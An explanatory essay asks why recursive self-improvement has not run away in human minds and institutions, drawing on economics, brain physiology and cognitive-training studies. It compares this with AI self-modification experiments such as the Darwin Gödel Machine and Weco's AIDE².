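# What limits self-improvement in human minds and institutions, and whether AI shares those limits

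## What recursive self-improvement is and why humans pose a puzzle

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which a system's gains in ability increase its capacity to make further gains. Researchers mostly use the term for artificial intelligence (AI). In this process, an AI system that is good at AI research helps build a better system, which is better at AI research in turn, and so on. Some researchers expect it to run very fast once it starts.

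People are general problem-solvers, and they can work on improving their own methods. They invented writing, arithmetic, universities, controlled experiments and computers, each of which made later inventions easier. By the definition above, that already counts as recursive self-improvement. It is therefore puzzling that no person, company, laboratory or state has turned one gain in ability into larger and larger gains until everyone else was far behind.

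Humanity's growth as a whole has accelerated over the long run, which qualifies the puzzle. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a mathematical study of AI feedback loops, cites work by the economist Michael Kremer, who found that the growth rates of population and of the economy had both risen substantially over the last million years. These rates were roughly proportional to the number of people alive. But the acceleration was very slow and depended on a growing population, which is very different from one mind or institution pulling far ahead of the rest.

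### Good's argument and the step it skips

The philosopher David Chalmers, in *The Singularity*, credits the basic argument to a 1965 article by I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on early computer designs. It takes Good only a few lines. Spelled out, the steps are:

1. Call a machine "ultraintelligent" if it can far surpass any human at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
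3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can.
4. Those machines could design better ones still, and so on.
5. So there would be an "intelligence explosion", and machines would leave human intelligence far behind.

Good did not write out the repetition in step 4, but *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* points out that he implied it. He thought the conclusion followed "unquestionably".

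Good's explosion doesn't follow from steps 1 to 4 without another premise about the size of the improvements, because "better" could mean only slightly better. Suppose every machine designs a better successor, but each improvement is half the size of the one before. Steps 1 to 4 all hold and the machines improve forever, but their ability never passes a fixed ceiling. Chalmers later named the missing premise the proportionality thesis, which says that within some class of systems, an increase in intelligence yields an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems they can design. He thought that denying this thesis was perhaps the most promising way to resist the argument.

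Researchers today have calculus, statistics and computers, so they are better at research than their predecessors in 1600, and some of what they discover is better ways of doing research. Something like steps 2 to 4 therefore holds for people, yet no explosion has followed. One explanation is that people improve their tools and methods but not the minds that use them, so the human case is a different process from the one Good had in mind. The other is that proportional returns, which the argument assumes, are rare, in which case machines may not get them either. Most of the disagreement about whether the human record is evidence about AI is about how much weight to give each explanation.

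### Return on reinvestment

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2013) reframed the missing premise as a question about quantities, using a nuclear reactor as an example. In December 1942, Enrico Fermi's team started the first human-made self-sustaining fission reaction in a pile of uranium and graphite bricks at the University of Chicago. When a neutron splits a uranium atom, the atom releases more neutrons, some of which split other atoms. The multiplication factor, k, is the average number of new neutrons each neutron produces this way.

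Fermi's team held the reaction down with rods that absorb neutrons, then drew one rod out a few inches at a time. At first, the number of neutrons rose for a while after each pull and then leveled off. After the last pull, k was 1.0006 and the number kept rising, doubling every two minutes until the team shut the pile down 28 minutes later.

For self-improvement, k is the return on reinvestment, meaning the size of the next gain divided by the size of the gain that made it possible. If the first gain is 10 units of ability and k is 0.5, the next gains are 5, 2.5, 1.25 and so on. The gains never stop, but they add up to no more than 20. For any k below 1, the total is the first gain divided by 1 − k. If k is 1, every round adds another 10, and if k is 1.1, each gain is 10% larger than the last.

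| k | First five gains | Total after 10 rounds | Total after 50 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10, 5, 2.5, 1.3, 0.6 | 20 | 20 |
| 0.9 | 10, 9, 8.1, 7.3, 6.6 | 65 | 99 |
| 1 | 10, 10, 10, 10, 10 | 100 | 500 |
| 1.1 | 10, 11, 12.1, 13.3, 14.6 | 159 | 11,639 |

A return below 1 can still produce a large total gain. At 0.9, the gains eventually add up to ten times the first one, and someone who watched only the first few rounds would have trouble telling this from runaway growth.

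The speed of a chain reaction depends on when the neutrons appear as well as on k. Most neutrons in a pile are prompt, meaning they appear at once, but a small share appear after a delay, and Fermi's pile needed the delayed ones to bring k above 1. According to Yudkowsky, if prompt neutrons alone had given the pile a k of 1.0006, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second.

Yudkowsky says he intends the reactor as an illustration, not an argument by analogy. He stresses that an intelligent system or a firm will probably try to get past an obstacle, whereas uranium bricks don't look for a way around the rod.

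He then sketches three positions on the value of k for AI. If k is well below 1, the gains die out quickly in a "fizzle", because most interesting problems need exponentially more computing power for each equal step in performance. If k is slightly above 1, AI gradually adds to the kind of growth the world economy already has. That economy has grown roughly exponentially for many decades, which Yudkowsky takes to mean that k is just above 1 for a world of people who reinvest what they discover. If k is far above 1, there is an explosion, and the case for expecting one depends heavily on the claim that humans never could reinvest in their brains.

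On that reading, humanity's return is respectable, and the question is why it has stayed so close to 1. For any single person or firm, part of the answer is that most of a gain doesn't help produce the next one. *Engelbart* (Yudkowsky, 2008) gives the example of an optimising compiler, a program that rewrites other programs to run faster. If it is run on its own code, it might become 50% faster, but only once, because a faster compiler doesn't find better optimisations. The essay's main case is Douglas Engelbart, the inventor of the computer mouse, who hoped to use computers to make people better at thinking, including about computers. But his group would have depended on the rest of the world for nearly all of its technology. A group that creates 1% of the progress it uses, and becomes 50% more productive, adds only 0.5% to its overall rate of progress.

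### Loops, automation, acceleration and explosion

People often use "recursive self-improvement" for several different claims at once. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) note this inconsistency and focus on one possibility, self-sustaining acceleration, which they define alongside three related terms.

A feedback loop exists when a system's outputs later become its inputs. This condition is very easy to meet. Engineers use computers to design computer chips, and farmers feed some of their harvest to the animals that pull the plough. Arguably most technologies have loops like these, and AI has had them for a long time.

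AI research is automatable once AI can, on its own, make improvements at least equal to those of human researchers at equal cost, though companies might still employ people because of regulation or because new technology spreads slowly. Good argued that an intelligence explosion follows from this condition, and Cunningham and colleagues object to that inference. Replacing human researchers with equally good machines doesn't make the next discovery easier, so a fully automated laboratory will slow down if discoveries get harder fast enough. Acceleration doesn't strictly need full automation either, since a feedback loop that still includes people may be strong enough for a time.

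Self-sustaining acceleration means that progress speeds up with no growth in outside inputs such as human labour or computing power, so fast progress alone does not show it. Cunningham and colleagues collect estimates that the staff of leading AI companies grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025, and the total stock of AI chips about 3.3-fold a year. Rapid improvement would be unsurprising with inputs growing this fast, even if the self-improvement loop were weak.

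The test is whether the percentage growth rate rises as the technology improves, which is a stricter condition than k being above 1. If a system with an ability of 100 gains 10, it has grown by 10%. If k is 1, the next gain is 10 on a base of 110, and growth slows to about 9%. If k is 1.1, the next gain is 11 on 110, which is 10% again, and the system grows like money at compound interest. The growth rate rises only if k is above 1.1. This assumes that every round takes equally long; shorter rounds could speed up growth by themselves.

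Cunningham and colleagues also estimate how close AI is to self-sustaining acceleration. They measure AI's ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks, and calculate that acceleration would sustain itself if each extra point made AI research at least 15% more productive. Their rough estimate for the period since coding agents appeared is about 9%, but they find that the figure has been rising and don't rule out reaching the threshold soon. The calculation relies on engineers' reports of how much AI helps them, so it is better evidence that AI is still below the threshold than of the exact gap. Acceleration also might not last once AI crosses the threshold, because some sources of growth run out. For example, if a piece of software already runs at half its maximum possible efficiency, AI can double its speed but can't improve it further.

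*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* defines an intelligence explosion mathematically, as AI capabilities going to infinity in finite time, and argues that probably no one in the field expects this to happen literally. It also shows that growth can be faster than any exponential without reaching infinity in finite time, so even extremely fast acceleration need not be an explosion in this strict sense. *Against the singularity hypothesis*, a philosophical critique, instead defines the idea by its effects, as accelerated growth in some quantity that leads to a discontinuity in human history. In everyday use, the term means very rapid growth in capability driven by AI systems that design better AI systems, and this looser meaning is usually the one worth debating.

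Humans have feedback loops, but these loops don't produce self-sustaining acceleration within a single mind or institution. The reason may have to do with which parts of themselves humans can improve.

### Product, method and mind

A person who wants a better bridge can work at three levels: the bridge itself, the methods used to build it, and, at the deepest level, the mind that devises those methods. Better methods, such as better mathematics or ways of testing materials, help with every later bridge. Yudkowsky uses a finer division into five levels and admits that the boundaries are partly arbitrary. A mathematician who can't work without pen and paper, for example, may have improved a method or extended a mind. But Yudkowsky seems right about the main distinction, that "inventing science is not rewriting your neural circuitry."

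The levels matter because a gain at one may do little for the level below. Word processors made it much easier to cut, paste and correct. Yudkowsky supposes that Engelbart overestimated tenfold how much of the work of writing comes from using a typewriter. In that case, a tool that Engelbart expected to make writers 20% more productive makes them only 2% more productive, because the hard part is finding good sentences and good arguments, and the tool doesn't change the brain processes that do this. The numbers are invented, but the mechanism is plausible, and it would keep k low for any improvement that stops at the level of tools.

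In a sufficiently advanced AI, the levels could merge. Suppose programmers give such a system an ordinary programming job: writing a better algorithm for storing and retrieving memories. If the system stores its own memories with the old algorithm, it can install the new one in itself, and its work becomes part of the mind that does the next job. The change could improve the system a lot, improve it a little or break it.

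### How developers make a language model

Most current AI systems that could take part in such a loop are built around a language model. The core of a language model is a neural network, a very large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. One version of Meta's Llama model has 70 billion of them, according to the guide *Understanding AI*.

Training sets the weights. In pretraining, the first and longest stage, the network processes an enormous amount of text and repeatedly predicts the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. After each batch of predictions, a program compares them with the real text and changes all the weights slightly to make the correct tokens more likely. People don't write the resulting knowledge in by hand and can't simply read it off the weights afterwards.

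A network trained only in this way can continue text but is still a poor assistant. Developers next use instruction tuning, which a primer from the Belfer Center describes as training on many examples of tasks with correct responses. They also use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems, a person or program scores the attempts, and training shifts the weights towards whatever scored well. The data, code, objectives and computing runs used in all these stages make up the training pipeline. After training, the weights normally stay fixed while people use the model.

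To carry out long tasks, the model also needs an agent scaffold, code that gives it tools, instructions and a memory, and feeds the results of each action back to it. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of self-improving AI, calls this the harness. Developers can change the scaffold without retraining the model.

The three levels roughly carry over to AI. An AI agent that corrects its own draft has improved a product, and the correction is lost when the task ends unless something stores it. A better scaffold is closest to a better method, and new weights are closest to a new mind. Liu and colleagues add the improver, which is whatever proposes, tests, chooses and applies changes. It may be a team of engineers, a fixed program or the agent itself. A fixed program can produce better and better agents without getting better at improving them, much as a school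 can produce excellent graduates for a century without getting better at teaching.

### The proposed limits

Writers have offered many reasons why human improvement does not run away. People can't rewrite their brains. A human generation takes decades, and every child has to relearn what its parents knew. Large groups spend much of their effort on coordination, and organisations often fail to pass on what works. New ideas get harder to find, and experiments take time however clever the experimenter is. Some of these would lower k, and others would lengthen each round. Fixed brains and long generations seem specific to human biology, while scarce ideas and slow experiments seem more likely to limit any researcher, human or not. The need for coordination might be a mainly human limit or one that any large group would face.

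## What people can and cannot change in their own brains

A person's brain changes all the time. Learning a language or a piano piece strengthens some connections between nerve cells (neurons) and weakens others. So when writers say that human intelligence runs on a fixed substrate, they mean that people have almost no direct control over how their brains are built, not that the brain stays the same.

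A pianist can change her brain by practising, but she can't choose which neural connections change. Nobody can look up the connections that hold a skill, copy them into another brain, or remove a bad habit by editing the connections behind it. If a change turns out badly, people can't restore their brain to an earlier state. They also can't add a billion neurons before a hard exam or make their existing neurons fire ten times faster. Genetic selection could change the brains of later generations, but not those of the people who use it.

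The effect on the return on reinvestment, k, is clearest in brain research. A scientist who discovers exactly how memory works still memorises things the same way as before. The discovery adds to human knowledge but doesn't improve the memory the scientist relies on for further research.

How much people lose by having limited control over their own brains depends partly on how much better a brain could be. If human brains are already close to the best that neurons allow, even perfect control would bring only a modest gain.

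### Energy and the birth canal

The brain makes up about 2% of an adult's weight but uses about 20% of the energy the body burns at rest, according to Scientific American's *The Physical Limits to Genius*. Other great apes use about 9% of their calories on their brains, and even that can require up to eight hours of foraging a day. The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel argues in the article that human ancestors could support larger brains only because they learned to cook, which gets far more calories out of the same food.

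The brain's energy use was a serious burden for an animal that had to find its own food, but it is small in absolute terms. Hofman (2014), in *Evolution of the human brain*, puts the brain's heat output at about 15 watts, or roughly 310 kilocalories a day. A brain twice as large, running at the same rate per gram, would need about four more slices of bread a day. Hofman concludes from theoretical work that energy and heat alone probably wouldn't limit brain size until the brain was ten times as large as it is now, since the heart and blood vessels could evolve to bring in more fuel and carry off more heat.

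Energy seems to limit how often each neuron can fire. Firing more often uses proportionally more energy, and neurons use about the same amount of energy across species even where they differ in size. *Scaling of Brain Metabolism with a Fixed Energy Budget per Neuron* suggests, from this constancy, that the supply to each neuron may already be near its limit. Hofman cites an estimate that the fibres of the neocortex, the brain's folded outer layer, can sustain only about seven pulses a second on average. Eating more therefore can't make a person's brain run much faster.

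The best-known anatomical explanation for why human heads aren't larger is the anthropologist Sherwood Washburn's "obstetrical dilemma". Walking upright favours a compact pelvis, but giving birth to a large-brained baby requires a roomy one. Washburn argued that, as a compromise, human babies are born at an early stage of brain development. At birth, their brains are 28% of the size of their mothers', compared with an average of 43% in other primates, according to *Take it to the limit*. Researchers still disagree about whether the pelvis or the mother's limited energy supply is responsible.

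The trade-off shows up in living women. *Organ Size and Metabolic Rate Co‐Vary with Dimensions of the Obstetric Pelvis* describes a large British study that linked wider birth canals to slower walking and more hip arthritis, and narrower ones to more obstructed labour and emergency caesareans.

Humans have the tightest fit between a newborn's head and the birth canal of any living ape, but squirrel monkeys, patas monkeys and the small nocturnal primates called galagos have an even tighter one. This makes birth dangerous for some of them. In one captive colony of squirrel monkeys, 16% of infants were stillborn. Torres-Tamayo, Schlager and colleagues (2026) compared the species in *Comparative primate analysis shows that humans are not unique* by measuring the opening of each one's birth canal in three dimensions and comparing it with the size of a newborn's head. They argue that earlier researchers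 misjudged other primates by applying measurements designed for the human pelvis.

The pelvis therefore probably doesn't set a hard limit on the size of the human brain. Much of the brain's growth happens after birth, and Hofman thinks adult brains could become larger without radical changes in development before and around birth. Surgeons can also bypass the birth canal by caesarean section. The limit is an accident of how our ancestors evolved to walk and give birth, rather than a result of anything about thinking.

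### Wiring, delay and noise

A larger brain also has a wiring problem that food and surgery wouldn't solve. If every processing unit has a direct line to every other, U units need U × (U − 1) lines. Ten units need 90 lines, and a hundred need 9,900, which is 110 times as many.

Real brains avoid this by leaving out most of the possible connections. Hofman estimates that each small module of the human cortex connects directly to about a thousand others, enough for a signal to get from one module to another in about two steps on average. Even so, wiring takes up a larger share of the space in larger brains. White matter, the brain's long-distance fibres, makes up 9% of the brain in pygmy marmosets and about 35% in humans. Hofman's model predicts that it would fill about half of a primate brain of 3,000 cubic centimetres, roughly twice the size of ours.

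Longer distances also mean longer delays. Ruthig, Edler von der Planitz and colleagues (2025), in *Short-range human cortico-cortical white matter fibers have thinner axons*, used an electron microscope to measure about 400,000 fibres from five human brains, and estimated their signal speeds from their thickness and insulation. The median was 3.4 metres a second for the long fibres that join the two halves of the brain and 2.7 for short ones between neighbouring areas. At 2.7 metres a second, a signal needs about 15 milliseconds to travel 4 centimetres, compared with about 1 millisecond to cross from one neuron to the next. The exact speeds are uncertain because they are calculated rather than measured and the donors were 60 to 78 years old, but they would have to be about 15 times higher for the 4-centimetre trip to take only 1 millisecond.

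Thicker axons, the fibres that carry neurons' signals, are faster but use more energy and space. Doubling an axon's width doubles its energy use but makes it only about 40% faster, as the physicist Vijay Balasubramanian explains in Scientific American. At that rate, doubling the speed takes an axon four times as wide, with sixteen times the cross-section. If all axons grew like this, they would push neurons further apart and signals would have further to travel. Most axons are no thicker in large brains than in small ones, which *Distribution of axon diameters in cortical white matter* attributes to the need to keep brains to a reasonable size.

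Thinner axons would save space, but heat limits how thin they can be. A neuron sends a pulse along its axon by opening ion channels, which are protein gates that let charged particles through. Random thermal motion also opens some of these channels. These stray openings average out in a thick axon with many channels, but a few can set off a false pulse in a very thin one.

*Stochastic Simulations on the Reliability of Action Potential Propagation in Thin Axons* (Faisal and Laughlin, 2007) modelled this for rodent and squid axons. False pulses were frequent enough to disrupt communication in axons thinner than about 0.08 to 0.1 micrometres. (Laughlin later gave Scientific American a higher limit, 0.15 to 0.2.) The axon branches that make local connections in the cortex average 0.3 micrometres, so they could be somewhat thinner, but they would then transmit less information. In a simulated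 axon 0.2 micrometres wide, random shifts in timing reduced the information in each pulse from 3.5 bits to 2.6 over a distance of 2 millimetres.

Models that combine these constraints give a rough estimate of how much more capacity the human brain could gain. In Hofman's model, processing capacity peaks at a brain volume of about 3,500 cubic centimetres, two to three times the present size, because beyond that point the growing cortex and its wiring take up space the rest of the brain needs. In another model he describes, the best size is only about twice the present one, and the capacity of today's human brain is 20–30% below the optimum. If that is right, reaching the optimum would bring a one-time gain in capacity of 25–43%.

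Both models assume that the brain keeps its present design, and Hofman accepts that new structures could evolve. Laughlin, in Scientific American's *The Limits of Intelligence*, doubts that there is a hard limit and expects diminishing returns instead, with each increase in size bringing less benefit than the one before. Diminishing returns would restrict self-improvement in much the same way as a hard limit.

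Some of these limits would apply to any computer. Signals take time to travel, wires take up room, and very small parts are unreliable. Engineers who shrink transistors face a similar noise problem, because the random presence of a single atom can change how a tiny transistor behaves. But the particular numbers, such as 3 metres a second and 0.1 micrometres, come from the brain's protein gates and fluid-filled fibres. Evolution has worked with these materials for some 600 million years and can't start again with different ones.

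### The hundred-step rule

Neurons are also slow, which leads to what Feldman, Fanty and colleagues (1987) call the hundred-step rule in *Computing with Structured Connectionist Networks*. People can name a picture, or decide whether a sound is an English noun, in about half a second. A neuron's basic operation takes a few milliseconds. At 5 milliseconds each, half a second leaves time for only 100 operations in a row. The best AI programs of the time took millions of steps on such tasks and were much less general.

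The rule limits the number of sequential steps rather than the total amount of work, because billions of neurons operate at once. This helps explain why people recognise a face easily but struggle to multiply two three-digit numbers in their heads. Recognition can rely on many comparisons made side by side, but multiplication needs intermediate results in the right order. A massively parallel system can still do a lot in a few steps. Yudkowsky's example is the world chess champion Garry Kasparov, who was a serious opponent for the computer Deep Blue while examining only about two moves a second.

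Electronic switches were already about a million times faster than neurons in 1987, according to Feldman and colleagues. They thought the brain's advantage lay in its connections, because a neuron can connect to thousands of others, while a component on an ordinary chip rarely connected to as many as six.

A person can take far more than a hundred steps by thinking about something for an afternoon. Someone who invents a better method of reasoning may need fewer steps, but nobody can make their neurons carry out each step faster.

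### Training, schooling, drugs and implants

People can't redesign their brains, but they might be able to make them work better. Working-memory training is probably the clearest test of this. Working memory is the ability to hold information in mind for a few seconds while using it, as in mental arithmetic. People with more of it tend to do better on tests of fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. If practice at memory tasks raised fluid intelligence, people could use the gain to learn the next skill faster, creating a feedback loop inside a single mind.

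Researchers have tested the idea many times. *Fluid Intelligence Is (Much) More than Working Memory Capacity* summarises a meta-analysis, which statistically combined the results of 87 studies. It reports the benefit of training as Hedges' g, the difference between the trained and control groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores vary. The last column of the table converts g into a percentage that is easier to interpret, assuming that scores follow a bell curve. If training had no effect, this would be 50%.

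| What the researchers tested | Hedges' g | Share of the control group that the average trained person outscores |
|---|---|---|
| The trained tasks or very similar ones | about 0.8 | 79% |
| Other working-memory tasks | about 0.3 | 62% |
| Verbal and nonverbal ability, reading, arithmetic | below 0.1 | below 54% |

The benefit shrinks quickly as the test becomes less like what people practised. On a typical intelligence scale, with a standard deviation of 15 points, an effect size (g) of 0.1 equals 1.5 points.

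People can easily mistake higher test scores after brain training for a benefit of the training. *Working memory training in healthy young adults* reports a randomised trial in which volunteers aged 18 to 40 trained their working memory online for six weeks, practised tasks that train processing speed, or did nothing. Those who trained got better at the tasks they practised, and their scores on several intelligence tests rose. But scores rose about as much in the group that did nothing, most likely because everyone was taking the tests for the second time. The trial also found no convincing gains on other working-memory tasks.

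Researchers disagree about how much the choice of control group explains the more positive results of working memory training. *Adaptive working memory training does not produce transfer effects* treats it as the key factor, while *The Effects of Working Memory Training on Brain Activity* cites a meta-analysis in which it made no difference. The disagreement hardly matters for self-improvement, because both papers report little or no evidence of transfer to broader abilities. The training is short, sometimes 10 or 12 hours in total, so these studies can't rule out that years of mental work would do more.

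An extra year of school seems to raise intelligence-test scores by a few points, and a child who has learned to read can learn many other things from books. This makes schooling the best candidate for a gain that helps to produce the next one. But the gains that help with later learning are mostly knowledge and methods. Reading doesn't give the child more neurons or faster ones, and the next child has to learn to read from the beginning.

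Average IQ test scores also rose in many countries during much of the twentieth century, by roughly three points a decade, a trend called the Flynn effect. The usual explanations include better schooling, nutrition and health. The rise was roughly steady instead of speeding up, and in some countries, including Norway and Denmark, scores later stopped rising and began to fall. This suggests that higher scores did not make societies much better at raising scores further.

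Stimulant drugs are an even weaker example of self-improvement. In healthy adults, they tend to improve memory and attention only slightly, and the effect wears off with the drug. A student who takes a pill on Monday may finish more work that day, but the extra work does not make a pill taken on Tuesday any more effective.

Brain implants come closest to changing the brain directly. So far they have mainly restored lost abilities, for example by letting people with paralysis move a cursor or produce speech. This can transform a patient's life without making the patient better at designing implants than the engineers who built the device. To start a loop of self-improvement, an implant would have to improve the thinking that implant research needs, beyond what a healthy engineer can already do with a keyboard and a screen.

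### Why evolution has not made the change already

One general reason to expect such disappointments is that natural selection has been adjusting brains for hundreds of millions of years, so a simple change that improved thinking without drawbacks would probably have evolved already. The philosopher Nick Bostrom and the neuroscientist Anders Sandberg call this the evolutionary optimality challenge. They don't think it rules out enhancement, but they think anyone proposing an enhancement should be able to explain why it hasn't already evolved. They accept three kinds of explanation.

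Some of the trade-offs that limited the human brain as it evolved have changed. A person whose brain burned an extra 300 kilocalories a day might have starved in a bad season 50,000 years ago, but today the extra food would cost little. A larger head at birth is also less dangerous where surgeons can perform a caesarean.

People also value things that natural selection doesn't favour. Selection favours whatever leaves more descendants, and clever people don't necessarily have many. Yudkowsky gives the example of John von Neumann, a mathematician reputed to be the smartest person who ever lived, who had one child.

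Evolution may also have been unable to make the change, because it works in small steps and each step has to be useful by itself. Yudkowsky describes a gene, B, that helps only in animals that already have gene A. Selection can't favour B until A is common, and it can't favour a gene that needs both A and B until both are common. A design that needs many new parts at once may never appear, however good it would be, which is why no animal has copper wire instead of axons.

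The challenge fits the record of stimulants fairly well. If a drug works by raising the level of a chemical that the brain already makes, a small mutation could probably have done the same. No such mutation has spread, which suggests a hidden drawback, such as worse sleep. But the challenge is only a reason to doubt small adjustments to the existing design. It gives much less reason to think that the design itself is the best possible, because evolution has tried so few alternatives.

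### Returns on brain size

Yudkowsky draws a more hopeful lesson from evolution. He argues that the growth of the human brain is evidence that the returns on thinking didn't fall as our ancestors became more intelligent.

His argument starts from the body's energy budget. A calorie can go to the brain, the immune system or any other organ, and selection should shift calories between organs until an extra one is about equally useful in each. Suppose a mutation lets the brain do the same work with 19% of the body's energy instead of 20%. If additional thinking were worth little, selection would favor a smaller brain and leave the saved energy for other organs.

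But our ancestors' brains grew. Yudkowsky puts the human brain at about four times the size of a chimpanzee's, though Hofman's weights of 1,350 and 420 grams make it closer to three. Yudkowsky infers from this growth that better "algorithms", or ways of using neurons, made additional neurons more valuable. Economists call this pattern the Jevons paradox: when a resource becomes more efficient to use, people sometimes use more of it.

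The inference concerns brains whose algorithms were improving at the same time. It doesn't mean that enlarging a brain without improving its algorithms brings rising returns, and Yudkowsky says we can learn very little about that from the evidence. He also points out that a brain 25% larger than average can't automatically produce superintelligence, since some people already have brains that large.

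The main objection, which he raises himself, is that selection for intelligence may have become stronger. Once people competed mainly by planning, talking and forming alliances, being slightly cleverer than one's neighbours could have become much more valuable. A brain can then keep growing even if each additional neuron contributes less. For example, if a given improvement in thinking becomes three times as valuable for survival, while an extra neuron improves thinking only half as much as before, the benefit of an extra neuron still rises by 50%. Brains could also have grown partly because they became easier to fuel, if Herculano-Houzel is right that cooking made calories much easier to get.

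Yudkowsky replies that diminishing returns can't have been too severe, or evolution would have stalled. A mutation that raises an animal's expected number of offspring by a fraction s has about a 2s chance of spreading through a whole population of N, which takes about 2 ln(N)/s generations. In a population of 10,000, a mutation with a 1% advantage has a 2% chance of spreading and needs about 1,800 generations to do so. With a 0.1% advantage, the chance falls to 0.2% and the time rises to about 18,000 generations, or 450,000 years at 25 years each. So the mutations that built the human brain must have had fairly large benefits.

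I think this reply only goes halfway.

It sets a minimum for the benefit to survival, and the objection is that survival may have come to depend more on small differences in intelligence. Yudkowsky concedes that stronger selection alone could explain why brain growth seems to have sped up.

The fossil record is evidence against the most pessimistic view, that every equal step in intelligence needs exponentially more hardware. Between *Australopithecus*, an early relative with a brain about the size of a chimpanzee's, and modern humans, brain size grew three- or fourfold, not a hundredfold, and the brain's algorithms also improved. This is still consistent with a wide range of values for k, including values below 1.

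## What an AI system can change about itself

An AI agent consists of files on a computer. A program with the right permissions can change the agent's scaffold, its weights or the training pipeline for its successor. It can also keep a copy of the old version and restore it if the change turns out badly. People can't do this with their brains, so the most clearly biological limit on human self-improvement doesn't apply to AI in the same form.

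Making a change is much easier than knowing whether it helps. Most random edits to a working program break it, and an agent that keeps harmful changes may become worse at choosing the next ones. Any self-improving system therefore needs a rule for deciding which changes to keep.

### From proofs to tests

The strictest rule is to keep only changes that provably help. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, worked out on paper how a program could follow this rule. The name refers to the logician Kurt Gödel. The machine works as follows:

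1. It starts with an ordinary problem-solving program and a second program that searches for proofs.
2. Its designers supply axioms that describe the hardware, the machine's own code, its surroundings and a utility function, which scores outcomes and subtracts the cost of computing time.
3. The proof searcher looks for a rewrite of the code together with a proof that making this rewrite now gives higher expected utility than leaving the code alone.
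4. Once it finds such a pair, the machine carries out the rewrite, which may replace any of its software, including the proof searcher.

The proof in step 3 has to show that switching now beats waiting, because a machine that leaves its code alone continues to search and might find a better rewrite later. Schmidhuber concludes that each rewrite is the best available, given the machine's axioms and resources, so the machine can't get stuck with a small improvement that blocks a larger one.

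The machine has to ignore any change it can't prove is an improvement. Gödel showed that any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, so even unlimited computing power wouldn't remove this problem. A real machine would also miss improvements whose proofs are too long to find. Schmidhuber replies that people can't do much with unprovable improvements either, but engineers routinely adopt them by trying the new version and seeing whether it works better.

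Systems built around language models cannot realistically prove that a change to themselves will be an improvement. For example, a tool for running software tests may help an agent, or it may confuse a model that learned to work with a different tool. The effect depends on billions of weights, and nobody has axioms from which to derive it. Later systems therefore run the changed version on a set of tasks and compare its scores with the original's. Testing is practical but does not guarantee an improvement, because a change can raise a score by luck or help only on the tasks in the test.

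### Scaffold code

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, applied this idea to a coding agent that rewrites its own scaffold. The first agent had a language model (Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the main experiment), a tool for running commands and a simple file editor. The system then went through 80 rounds:

1. A fixed program picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents, favouring those with high scores and few working offspring.
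2. A separate model, OpenAI's o1, reads the log of a task that the parent failed and suggests one general improvement.
3. The parent carries out the suggestion in a copy of its own code.
4. The new agent attempts 10 coding tasks. If it can still edit code, it attempts 50 more, and the strongest agents go on to a total of 200.
5. The archive keeps every agent that still runs and can edit code, even if its score has fallen.

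The agents couldn't change any model's weights, the tests or the rules of the archive. They made useful changes to their scaffolds, including editing part of a file instead of overwriting all of it, making several attempts at a task, and using another model to choose the best attempt.

The table gives the best scores on two sets of programming tasks. SWE-bench uses real problems from open-source software, and Polyglot covers several programming languages.

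| Version of the system | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| First agent, before any changes | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| The first agent writes every change | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Always changes the agent with the best score | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Keeps only the latest working agent, with no archive | 23.0% | 14.0% |

The third row matters most for recursive self-improvement. In that version, the agents got better at coding, but the original agent kept making all the changes. The score rose by 19 points on SWE-bench, compared with 30 when improved agents made the changes. This suggests that agents that were better at coding were also better at improving agents. Luck probably doesn't explain all of the difference, since three runs of the full system on Polyglot averaged 40.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points.

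But the improved agents did only part of the work of improving themselves. They wrote the code, while o1, which never changed, decided what to fix. The archive, which people designed, mattered at least as much as self-modification. Agents that rewrote themselves without an archive gained only 3 points on SWE-bench and nothing on Polyglot, because one bad change hampered every later one.

Zhang and colleagues also report that 51.3% of the new agents in the full system could still edit code, compared with 32.5% when the first agent made every change. The difference may reflect more skilful self-modification, but it partly reflects which agents the system chose as parents, because the figure was also 32.5% in the version without an archive, where agents did modify themselves.

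On SWE-bench, the gains carried over to a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. With that model, the first scaffold scored 19.0% and the best evolved one scored 59.5%. On Polyglot, the gains almost disappeared when the researchers switched from o3-mini, the model used in that experiment, to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The first scaffold then scored 35.6% and the best evolved one scored 36.8%.

An agent's coding score is an imperfect guide to how well its offspring will perform. An agent that solves 45% of tasks but produces only broken offspring is less useful than one that solves 40% and produces offspring that solve 50%. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, describes a successor called the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which judges agents by their whole line of descendants. Two other systems, Hyperagents and Gödel Agent, go further by letting agents edit the procedure that makes the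 changes, according to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026).

### Testing the improver

The AI company Weco has tested more directly whether an improved agent is better at improving agents. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes Weco's system, AIDE², which has two loops. In the inner loop, a research agent works on a task with a measurable result, such as training a model to make accurate predictions, until it has used up a fixed budget. In the outer loop, another agent rewrites the research agent's code.

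The research agent sees only a public score while it works, but its grade comes from hidden data. The system keeps a rewrite only if the average grade beats the best so far. The models stay fixed, with Gemini 3 Flash in the inner loop and Claude Opus 4.7 in the outer one. Every version has the same budget, so a better grade can't come from a larger budget.

In eight days, the system tried 99 rewrites and kept seven. The best grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778, compared with 0.749 for an agent that Weco's staff had developed over two years. Two further runs kept two and four rewrites. The final agent also matched or beat the human-made one on four outside benchmarks, including a weather-forecasting task unlike anything it had faced during selection.

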